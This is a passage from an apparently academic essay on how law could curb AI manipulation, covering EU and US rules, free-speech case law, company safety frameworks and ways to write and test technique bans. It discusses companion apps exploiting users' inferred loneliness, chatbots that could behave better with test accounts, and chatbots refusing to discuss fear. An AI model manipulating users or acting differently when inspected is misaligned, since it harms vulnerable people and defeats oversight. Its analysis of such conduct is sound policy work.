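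Children may get more specific protection from the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. It would require companion apps accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, calls this a shift from regulating what AI tells children to regulating how it interacts with them, and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A rule about likely dependency is easier to apply than one about proven damage, but someone still has to predict a design's effects over months or years, which is hard to do from four-week studies.

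### Company thresholds

AI developers that worry about manipulation usually ask what a malicious user could do with a model, and promise stronger safeguards once the model reaches a certain capability. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, so that one could reasonably expect severe, large-scale harm. Two months later, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model used in its own manipulation experiments, had not reached the level.

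OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. In 2024 the company had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium and its other three risks as low. OpenAI explained that the second version dealt with severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation and on investigations of misuse.

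The two frameworks differ on whether to include persuasion, but neither would cover the companion app, because a message that gets 20,000 people to pay €60 is far from severe harm on a large scale. Capability thresholds are designed for a model that could help swing an election or talk officials into a disaster, and they may be a reasonable way to prepare for such a model. They also give companies a great deal of control, since a developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and can remove a category altogether, as OpenAI did.

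The EU has limited that freedom somewhat. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Google and OpenAI have signed it. However, the code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, and it too addresses large-scale risks.

### Whether policy should wait

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, so that governments respond to real risks instead of hype. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster. Governments could encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who examine AI systems.

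The history of political microtargeting supports waiting for evidence. A legislature that acted in 2017 on press reports about personality profiling might have banned it and considered the problem solved. But personalization turned out to add very little persuasive effect, so the ban would have targeted the wrong feature and placed some burden on campaigns that used data honestly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can make governments systematically neglect some risks. The available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can more easily study harms that are familiar and measurable. A scientific-sounding demand for evidence can also be a delaying tactic, as when tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research while people died from smoking.

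The Commission's review shows how this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Member states had no data because enforcement had not begun, the incident database could not record what victims never noticed, and the companion company had never compared its messages. These gaps are understandable, but together they lead to the conclusion that more monitoring is needed, and the review could reach that same conclusion every year.

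But Casper and his co-authors want early rules that make companies produce and share information, for instance by registering their models, assessing risks, documenting how systems work and letting outsiders examine them. They do not argue for banning techniques without evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar. Both papers would support making the companion company test its renewal message and hand over the results, but they give little support to a permanent ban adopted before those results arrive.

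They leave open what should happen before the evidence is in. A duty to test lets the company keep sending its message until the results arrive, whereas a provisional ban stops it until the company shows that the message is harmless. The right choice seems to depend on how much harm waiting does, and to whom. A company that has to use a plain notice for a year loses some renewals, but people may die if a crisis service has to stop inferring which callers are suicidal, so that service should be free to continue during the tests.

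Alegre would object that both papers are about the effects of AI, not about intrusion. But a regulator enforcing a technique-based ban would also need evidence, so the dispute is about which facts it should have to establish before acting.

### The three kinds of rule compared

Every rule will sometimes allow manipulation that it should stop or forbid influence that it should allow. Harm-based rules mostly err by allowing too much. Technique-based rules are more likely to forbid too much, although they can also miss new, unlisted techniques. A legislature that regards each intrusion as a violation of an absolute right will find allowing too much far worse, while one that doubts whether the techniques work will worry more about forbidding too much.

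| | Harm-based rule | Likely-distortion rule | Technique-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive; proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10(1) | Ban on subliminal advertising; proposed blacklist of deceptive designs |
| **What must be proved** | A covered technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm (the last two actual or likely), and a plausible link between them | That the practice is likely to distort a consumer's decision | That the company used the listed method |
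| **Who must prove it** | The authority that supervises AI products | A consumer authority, or whoever brings the case | The regulator; the company, if it claims an exemption |
| **What it may wrongly allow** | Manipulation whose harm is small, slow or hidden | Messages that work only on unusual people; manipulation outside commerce | Techniques that nobody has listed |
| **What it may wrongly forbid** | Products blamed for harm that had other causes | Fair sales methods whose influence an official misjudges | Listed methods that do not work, or that help people |
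| **The companion app's renewal message** | Legal, unless significant harm is likely | Possibly illegal | Illegal if the list covers secret use of an inferred weakness |

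## Whether a ban would itself violate freedom of expression and thought

The companion company could agree that freedom of thought is absolute and still challenge a ban in court. The ban would stop the company from sending certain words and its users from receiving them, and freedom of expression covers both. Because that right is qualified, the state would have to show that the ban is necessary, which is hard to do without evidence that the technique has any effect. A legislature that banned a technique to avoid proving efficacy or harm might only delay that argument until the first lawsuit.

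### The European and UN tests

Article 10 of the European Convention protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to companies and their advertising. A ban on the renewal message would therefore need a legal basis clear enough for the company to foresee what is forbidden. A statute that prohibited "manipulation" without defining it might fail this test, since philosophers disagree about what the word means. The ban would also need to pursue one of the legitimate aims listed in Article 10. One of these, protecting the rights of others, easily covers freedom of thought.

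The state would then have to show that the ban is "necessary in a democratic society". The court looks for a pressing social need, sufficient reasons, and a measure proportionate to its aim. It gives states wide discretion over commercial messages and very little over political ones. The renewal message is commercial, and the company could send a plain notice instead, so the court would probably uphold a narrow ban even on weak evidence.

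For political techniques, the most useful precedent is *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio, whatever its message, which prevented a campaign group from broadcasting a television advertisement that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage. The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, without requiring the government to show that this advertisement would distort public debate. The majority accepted that a state may choose a general rule over case-by-case judgment, and gave weight to how carefully Parliament and expert bodies had examined the rule.

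The judges still wanted reasons to think the whole category was dangerous. They pointed to the power of broadcasting and the risk that wealthy groups would buy up airtime. A government defending a ban on political microtargeting would find it harder to give such reasons, because personal data added little to chatbots' persuasiveness in the largest experiments.

Article 19 of the ICCPR sets a similar test, which the Human Rights Committee words more strictly. Its General comment No. 34 (2011) requires a state to demonstrate the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and to establish a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. How much proof the state needs depends on what it says it is protecting people from. Nobody has the evidence to show that lonely users will make bad decisions, but if the threat is the intrusion itself, the state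 can prove it from the company's own records, because sending the message is the interference.

### What American courts demand

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has found that it also guarantees freedom of thought, but has applied that guarantee mainly to stop governments from protecting people's minds.

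In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish someone for possessing obscene films at home. Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. Justice Thurgood Marshall, whom Cheong (2024) quotes in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, objected to "giving government the power to control men's minds". In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, which is made without real children. The government had argued that the images encouraged abusers. The Court answered that the government may not pass laws to control private thoughts, and that the link between the images and later abuse was too remote to justify the ban.

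Alegre sees the danger to thought as coming from the sender of a message, whereas in these two cases it came from the censor. But the man in Georgia had chosen his films, and whoever made them knew nothing about him. Neither judgment deals with a sender who secretly exploits a weakness it has found in the recipient.

*Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) set the standard of proof for restrictions on commercial speech. Florida prohibited accountants from approaching potential business clients uninvited, in person or by telephone, on the theory that accountants eager for clients would overreach. The state had no studies or anecdotes to support this. The Court held that a state must show, with more than "mere speculation or conjecture," that the harms are real and that its rule will materially reduce them.

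Fifteen years earlier, however, the Court had upheld a similar ban for lawyers. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old who was in hospital, in traction after a car crash, and got her to sign a contract. Ohio did not have to prove that he had harmed her. The Court accepted a preventive rule because undue pressure was likely in that setting and there were no other witnesses. In *Edenfield* it distinguished *Ohralik* partly because business owners can protect themselves. The companion app's user is much more like the hospital patient, since he is alone on a Sunday night with an app he has told about his fears. *Ohralik* is therefore probably the best American precedent for banning the renewal message without proof of harm, although the Court has since stressed how narrow it is.

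The standard is much higher outside commercial speech. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) concerned a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California cited studies linking the games to aggression and argued that a legislature may act on its own prediction when the science is unsettled. The Court replied that the studies showed correlation at best, that the effects were small, and that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", which is close to the reverse of the precautionary principle.

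Trials of AI persuasion are stronger evidence of causation than California's studies, because they assign people at random. But they show that chatbots change opinions, which American courts do not regard as harm. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales visits. The Court said that "the fear that speech might persuade" is no lawful reason to silence it. It suggested that a general privacy law might have been easier to uphold than one aimed at marketers.

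Even a ban on a tool with obvious victims can face a free speech challenge. Minnesota prohibited software that lets users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming the law violates free speech. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, but MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court put it on hold in October while the case continues.

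### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Defenders of a ban can try to avoid these standards by arguing that the First Amendment does not cover a chatbot's output, because software has no thoughts of its own to express. The mother of a Florida teenager made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Her son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and according to Verfassungsblog (2025), she alleged, among other things, that the app was psychologically manipulative. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes the precedent she relied on, in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, invoked his freedom of speech. The judges held that a cat has no such right because it is not a person.

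In May 2025 the trial judge in *Garcia* said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed either point. It also reports that in another case, *Walters*, a court applied ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's words. More rulings will probably follow. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one of them, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the two sides are already arguing about the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

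Most lawyers who write about the question think the First Amendment protects at least some of what chatbots produce. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the right to receive ideas whatever their source, and on the expressive choices developers make when they select training data and set guardrails. A good precedent for the first argument is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, without asking whether the foreign senders had any rights. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected the views that everything is speech and that nothing is.

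The argument about software has limits. Suppose a church runs a chatbot that answers questions about services and funerals. From a widow's questions, the software infers that she is afraid of dying alone. Without disclosing this inference, it tells her that God never abandons the faithful and that the congregation would love to see her on Sunday. Although the chatbot itself believes nothing, it is expressing the church's doctrine, so a government that forbade the message would be silencing the church.

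The argument is stronger against the companion company. Its engineers told the software to maximise renewals, and nobody there believes the companion is worried or wants to tell the user that it is. If the message expresses no one's opinion, the only speech right left is the user's right to receive it. To invoke that right, he would have to insist on receiving a message whose purpose the company had hidden from him.

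### Banning a method and leaving the viewpoint alone

Defenders of a ban compare it to a town's rule against loudspeaker vans at night, which applies whatever the vans advertise. They say a ban would likewise apply to a way of influencing people and would treat socialist and conservative messages alike. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) thinks that many chatbot outputs are protected but agrees that governments can still regulate them, depending on what a rule tries to do and how its enforcement affects speech.

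A ruling from August 2026 supports this reply. California bars platforms from sending minors feeds built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to suspend the law, and he refused. He reasoned that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, whereas a platform shows cat videos only because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, and he called the personalized feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Software that chooses guilt-inducing messages because they sell subscriptions makes the same kind of prediction.

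The ruling is preliminary and concerns children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes it for treating recommendations as expressing nothing, and notes that the Supreme Court had deliberately left that question open. The platforms also choose among posts that other people wrote, while the companion company's software writes the message itself, so it is harder to call the choice of words a mere calculation.

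Method was harder to separate from message in a case against Netflix. A girl had taken her own life after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. Her family argued that they were suing over Netflix's use of data about its viewers to target vulnerable children, not over the programme itself. Tone recounts that the court rejected this argument, saying "Without the content, there would be no claim."

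The church's chatbot is a still harder case. A rule against secretly using an inferred fear mentions no viewpoint, but the church's message is about that fear. Under the rule, the church could not offer its consolation to the people its software had identified as needing it, though it could offer it to everyone else. The rule would barely affect a political party that campaigned on tax rates, while it would considerably restrict a religion that speaks to grief. Lawmakers could exempt religion, but then the legality of the message would depend on its content and speaker, and they could no longer claim the rule was neutral. The reply is sound for the companion company, whose message has no content apart from the pressure, but it is weak wherever an honest speaker has something to say about what frightens the listener.

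### Setting an absolute right against a qualified one

Defenders of a ban can also argue that courts need not balance the two rights, because freedom of thought is absolute and the company's freedom of expression cannot excuse violating it. But the company will deny that its message interferes with freedom of thought. If the judges decide that only serious interference counts, as Bublitz and others propose, the company will again ask for evidence that its message meets that threshold.

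Courts have sometimes let the inner freedoms outweigh freedom of expression, with results that should worry supporters of a ban. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Austria to seize a satirical film about God, Jesus and Mary to protect the religious feelings of local Catholics. The court based that protection on Article 9. Yet nobody had made the Catholics watch the film, and its poster and the reputation of the play it was based on gave them fair warning.

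In the church's case both sides can appeal to freedom of thought, so the fact that the right is absolute does not settle which side should prevail. The regulator wants to keep the widow's fears from influencing what she believes. The widow may argue that she has a right to adopt a religion, that people often do so because they are afraid of death, and that the government has no business deciding which of her reasons are good enough.

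This reply carries little weight in American law. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a user has no constitutional right against the app. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared that the treaty's main articles would not be directly enforceable in American courts.

### When officials decide what counts as manipulation

A law that protects freedom of thought requires someone to decide when people's thinking is free. McCarthy-Jones (2024), in *Freedom of thought is threatened by states, big tech and even ourselves*, supports a stronger right but warns that an absolute one could "run roughshod over other important concerns". Activists, for example, might try to silence their opponents by claiming that their speech is manipulative. His own examples show how broadly the right could be interpreted. He thinks that listing candidates alphabetically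 on a ballot paper arguably violates voters' freedom of thought, because those listed first gain a small advantage.

Civil liberties groups have the same worry about chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Cheong describes existing Chinese rules that require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid challenging national unity, for instance by discussing independence for Tibet or Taiwan. Officials could easily present such rules as protection for people's minds.

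Governments have accused religious minorities of manipulating people for decades. In 2004 a Moscow court dissolved the city's Jehovah's Witnesses community, partly for using "mind control" on its members. The European Court of Human Rights condemned the decision in *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010). The court noted that "mind control" has no accepted scientific definition, and that the Russian courts had not named anyone whose freedom of conscience the techniques had violated.

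A law that forbids certain methods of persuasion can still be used against particular beliefs. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh outlawed religious conversion by force, fraud or "allurement" in 2021. The statute names no religion, but it counts warnings of "divine displeasure" as allurement and exempts people who return to their previous faith. Rights groups say that the police use it mainly against Muslims and Christians. French legislators considered an offence of "mental manipulation" in 2000, when they wanted to act against sects, but dropped it after churches and human rights advisers objected. The law they passed instead punishes people who abuse someone's psychological subjection and lead them to do something seriously harmful to themselves.

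These cases give critics a good argument for requiring proof of harm, because a prosecutor who must produce an injured person will find it harder to go after a congregation or an opposition party. But the Russian judges did claim to have found harm, including broken families. They lacked specific evidence, which a ban on techniques can also require. If a regulator had to show from a company's files which fear the software inferred and which message it selected, it could not use the law against people who preach on doorsteps.

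Defenders also answer that an absolute right binds the state before it binds anyone else. Shaheed records reports of re-education programmes and forced psychiatric treatment, and a government with access to people's chatbot conversations would have better tools than those. A ban that covered officials would forbid a ministry to target wavering citizens through their anxieties, however good its cause. Leaving the technique legal does not stop governments from using it. A ban's ability to stop them depends on courts being willing to enforce it against the government, and in the countries where people most need the ban, they usually are not.

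### People who want to be persuaded

A ban could also violate the freedom of thought of the smoker who told his app to push hard. If freedom of thought means control over one's own mind, it should include the freedom to use tools that change that mind. He knows his resolve will weaken, so he has arranged for the app to stop him. A ban that took the app away for his own good would override his decision about how to manage his own thinking. *Stanley* suggests that an American court would take his side.

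Some users of companion apps could say the same. A man may know that a program writes his companion's lines and still enjoy being missed. His claim is weaker than the smoker's if he doesn't know about the profile, because nobody can choose a method that a company is hiding, but it becomes strong once he does. Only an argument that he is being exploited, or a doubt about whether a lonely person can choose freely, would then justify stopping him. That doubt could also justify supervising many other purchases by lonely people.

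Chatbots also help people think. Cheong calls this "thinking out loud with AI" and believes it matters especially to people with disabilities or language barriers, who may have few other safe places to try out an idea. Shaheed quotes Canada's Supreme Court as observing that many thoughts take definite form only when someone expresses them. If so, a rule about what a chatbot may say also affects what its user can work out. An overcautious company might comply with a ban by making its chatbot refuse to discuss fear or loneliness at all.

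Enforcing a ban could also intrude on freedom of thought. An inspector might read eight months of a man's private conversations to check how the companion app used what it knew about him. That would violate the first of Alegre's three protections, the right to keep one's thoughts private. Cheong wants the law to protect such records from the government.

### Continuing oversight in place of a ban

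Cheong concludes that eliminating AI manipulation entirely is "unrealistic". The people who write the training data, build the model, adapt it and use it all shape its behaviour, so manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it. A list of forbidden acts will therefore miss much of it. Cheong shares Bublitz's worry that courts avoid applying an absolute right, and wants them to vary their scrutiny instead, as they do with speech. Courts would consider, for example, whether the speaker has a monopoly, what other sources the listener has, and how the influence affects people's thinking.

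Instead of a ban, Cheong proposes two safeguards within the industry. The first is an AI Subject Review Board, required at every laboratory above a certain size and modelled on the committees that approve university research on human beings. Following guidelines from a federal agency, the boards would assess risks to users' autonomy, check that users understand how the system may influence them, and keep monitoring it after release. The second is a code of professional ethics for AI engineers, perhaps with licences that they could lose, as doctors and lawyers can. Engineers know where the problems are, and a professional duty would give them a reason to resist pressure from the sales department.

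This plan avoids most conflicts with freedom of expression because the state would regulate a procedure without forbidding any message. Companies might still object to being forced to publish information about their systems. Cheong expects courts to accept such duties if they are limited to facts, since they don't require anyone to profess a belief.

The plan's weakness is that the boards would belong to the companies they oversee. University committees are more independent, and one still approved the Reddit experiment. A size threshold aimed at developers of large models might also miss the companion company, which could rent its model from one of them. If a board did review the renewal message, it could reject the message immediately, without a trial or a theory of the inner forum. But it could also approve the message, and the user would have no right to complain.

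Alegre would object that no board should be able to approve an attempt to manipulate people, even a failed one. Cheong does not think a failed attempt is manipulation, since the definition in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* requires the system to influence or alter what the user believes, decides or does. A legislature could still combine the two proposals by banning the few techniques that have no honest use, where the free-speech objection is weakest, and leaving cases like the church's chatbot to continuing review.

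## How a ban on techniques could be written, tested and enforced

Even a legislature that bans only techniques with no honest use has to describe them clearly enough for an inspector to check whether an AI system uses them. The regulator would then only have to prove that a company supplied or used an AI system that applied a banned technique.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the EU's newest AI prohibition, a ban on "nudification" apps. It covers any system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. An authority only has to check what the system produces and whether the person agreed. A manipulative message is much harder to recognise than a fake nude, so a ban on influence techniques needs a different trigger (the fact that brings a system under the rule). The main candidates are what a system infers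 about people, what its makers set it to achieve, what they conceal, and where or on whom they use it.

### Prohibited inferences

A rule about inputs might read:

> No one may use an AI system to infer a person's emotions, psychological weaknesses or personality and then use the inference to choose what to show, tell or offer that person.

Evidence that a company used a banned technique would be in its user profiles, which record what the software inferred about each person, and in the logs of how it picked each message. The easiest way to comply in form only is to stop recording the inferences. A company that sells an AI companion, for example, could delete the "fear of rejection" field from its profiles and have one model read a user's old chats and write the message asking them to renew, all in a single step. Its database would then contain nothing about users' fears, but the messages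 might not change.

An inspector could still find out by opening accounts for matched pairs of fictional users. Both users in a pair might be 40-year-old men who write about 300 words most evenings, but one mentions eating alone and the other writes about his vegetable garden. If the accounts that mention eating alone keep getting messages from a worried companion at renewal time, while the gardening accounts get a plain notice, the software is using loneliness, whatever its database contains. This test measures how the software treats different accounts, not how messages affect people. The inspector manipulates nobody, so Alegre's objection to Facebook's experiment doesn't apply.

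Test accounts have to look real. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and a chatbot company could similarly make its chatbot behave better with accounts that are a week old and never pay. Test conversations also have to be long. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. They got ChatGPT to explain self-harm within two minutes, but it took 65 minutes to get a suicide plan.

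### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI that recognises emotions in the workplace, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban also covers schools and universities, and its only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. An authority does not have to show that the software distorted anyone's behaviour or did any damage.

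Recital 44 of the Act justifies the ban partly by the weak science behind emotion recognition systems. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that scientists do not agree that these systems are reliable. The recital also cites differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations, and the unequal power between employers or schools and the people they monitor.

Legislators therefore treated doubts about whether a technology works as a reason to ban it, although companies usually cite such doubts as a reason not to. The legislators' reasoning is less convincing for persuasion techniques. An inaccurate emotion detector can get a worker fired, but a sales message that influences nobody does no harm beyond any intrusion. If emotion detectors became accurate, the only argument left for banning them would be the one about unequal power.

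The ban also has a large gap, because the European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and exclude the analysis of written text. An employer that scans workers' messages for signs of anger may therefore escape the ban, although Article 5(1)(f) itself contains no such limit and the Court of Justice could read it more broadly. A Californian bill, AB 1883, would avoid this gap by barring employers from using AI surveillance tools, defined to include tools that collect communications, to infer workers' emotional states. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports that both chambers passed the bill in August 2026 but that the governor had not signed it by early October.

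Little is known about how authorities enforce the EU ban. Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision of the AI Act's prohibitions as highly fragmented, because each member state appoints its own authorities. Denmark's regulator announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act for inferring emotions, but at least one has issued such a fine under data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using software to detect customers' emotions in recorded calls and decide whom to call back first.

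### Profiling limits in advertising

Two other EU laws restrict the data used to target a message, whether or not the message works. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. It also forbids advertisements based on any profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. In 2024 civil society groups complained that advertisers could target LinkedIn users by the groups they had joined, which might reveal such sensitive data. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and the company removed the option in the EU without anyone having to show that an advertisement had influenced a user.

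The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may target people online only with data collected from them directly, and only if they have given separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data even with consent. Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Campaigns that had never profiled anyone lost those platforms too. A narrow rule can have broad effects if companies find it cheaper to drop a line of business than to prove that they comply.

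Neither law would stop the companion app's renewal message. The company sends it inside its own product, and loneliness counts as sensitive data only if an authority treats it as information about health.

### Prohibited objectives

A second approach is to regulate what a system's makers set it to achieve:

> No one may train, tune or instruct an AI system to increase a person's purchases, use of a service or agreement with an opinion unless there are effective limits on the methods the system uses.

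An inspector would examine what the training rewarded and the system instructions (the standing text that tells a model how to behave), and read the experiment logs to see why one version of the product replaced another. This wording of the ban covers the shopping assistant that secretly steered people towards sponsored books, even though it inferred nothing about their weaknesses. It also covers a political party's openly labelled campaign chatbot, so it would need an exemption for open advocacy.

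A company could comply in form only by adding "never manipulate the user" to the system's instructions while still choosing whichever version gets the most users to renew their subscriptions. It could also train the system to maximise satisfaction, but measure satisfaction just after the companion has complimented the user. The word "effective" is meant to prevent this kind of compliance. If the logs show that the company has never rejected a profitable version because of the techniques that version used, the limits probably don't affect its choices.

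A rule about objectives is also well suited to manipulation that emerges from training without anyone planning it. A statute could let the regulator order any company to stop using a listed technique, whether or not anyone intended it, but fine only a company that knew about the technique or would have found it through reasonable testing. The companion company, which set its software to maximise renewals and never checked how it did so, would face both the order and the fine.

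### Concealment

A rule against hidden influence could be shorter:

> No one may use an AI system to influence a person's decision without making clear to that person whose interests the system serves and what it has inferred about them.

The evidence would again be the company's files, compared with what appeared on the user's screen. A company could easily escape a ban on concealment by adding a sentence about "personalized communications" to its privacy policy. A stricter statute could require the explanation to appear beside the message, but in the e-book experiment even clear labels and warnings made little difference to what people chose. Concealment therefore works better as one element of an offence than as the whole offence.

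### Prohibited settings and audiences

Legislatures have made the most use of a fourth kind of trigger, which depends on the product and its users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots. Three of these laws are in effect and nine start in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency.

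Connecticut's law is the closest to a technique-based ban. It forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. A rule on this model might read:

> No one may offer a companion system to a person under 18 if it is reasonably foreseeable that the system can claim to be hurt when the user leaves, or discourage the user from seeking help from other people.

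A regulator could enforce a ban with test conversations. One clear example of the forbidden behaviour would be enough to show a breach, so the regulator would not need to find a child who had experienced it.

Most of these protections end at 18. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the Oregon and Washington laws restrict "simulated-abandonment messages" only for minors. The invented companion's message saying it is worried that its user is about to leave would probably count as one if he were a minor, but he is an adult. A legislature that wanted to protect more people could look at the groups ODIHR describes as particularly vulnerable to interference with thought, including the elderly, people with mental disabilities and people in custody.

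A company could most easily avoid such a rule by calling its product something else. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) quotes a bill in the US Congress that would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is simulating companionship, friendship or similar interaction. The bill would not cover a general assistant, even though Goutbeek notes that many people who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally started out using it for work. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. Goutbeek would instead base duties on how people are observed to use a system, regardless of how it is marketed.

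Federal enforcement has been slow. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no enforcement actions. After the *Garcia* lawsuit, several states began investigating Character.AI, a popular companion service, and identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law. The company then went bankrupt. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that the company's voluntary limits on minors' access were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

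### China's companion rules

China's rules protect adults as well. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to AI that simulates a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not induce emotional dependency, or design a service to control users' psychology or replace real social interaction. They also may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights, a clause that still depends partly on harm. Another provision applies without any harm. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep him there by continuing the conversation. That would forbid many of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas found, and an inspector can test compliance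 by typing "goodbye" and checking whether the service stops.

Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch, and app stores must check that they have. The largest platforms, Doubao and Qwen, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Both closed their user-built companions around the deadline, while many smaller apps carried on. Just Security reports that some users had about ten days before losing characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, sent its users to another of its apps, whose privacy policy said only that it "may" require age verification.

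The article on dependency and manipulation also contains China's usual ban on content that violates "socialist core values", but another legislature could copy the rule about leaving a conversation and leave out that ban.

### Horiuchi's proposal for mental-state inference

In *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), Shinnosuke Horiuchi of Rikkyo University in Tokyo proposes a trigger that doesn't depend on the product or the kind of data. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score may come from a device that measures brain activity or from the applicant's old online posts. California's privacy law gives special protection to neural data, a category that excludes information inferred from other sources, so two applicants rejected because of the same score may have different rights.

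Horiuchi would base a rule on inferences about people's minds, whether or not they are true. It would apply whenever technology produces a score, label or similar output that can be linked to a person, and someone treats that output as evidence of how the person thinks or feels. A company could not avoid the rule by calling the output "engagement" or "risk" if it used it as a judgement about someone's mind. The rule would not cover ordinary recommendations based on what people have chosen, or one person's guess about another's mood.

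Once the rule applies, seven questions determine what follows. They ask, among other things, whether the inference was secret, whether it affects a major decision such as a job or a loan, and whether the person could realistically refuse. Most practices would remain legal, with one of three levels of duties. A practice would be presumptively prohibited in either of two situations:

- The system infers something about a person and automatically acts on it without consent, in a way that can materially override or redirect her actions, treatment or choices.
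- The inference is secret, or the person cannot realistically refuse it. It also concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion or a trait that reveals a vulnerability, and someone uses it for a major decision or for personalized manipulation.

The companion app's message fits the second description fairly well. The app secretly infers that the user fears rejection, and the message exploits that vulnerability. Horiuchi's definition of personalized manipulation requires that a message be "designed" to impair the user's judgement, and the company could argue that this one wasn't. That argument would be weaker if the definition also covered companies that failed to check whether their messages had that effect.

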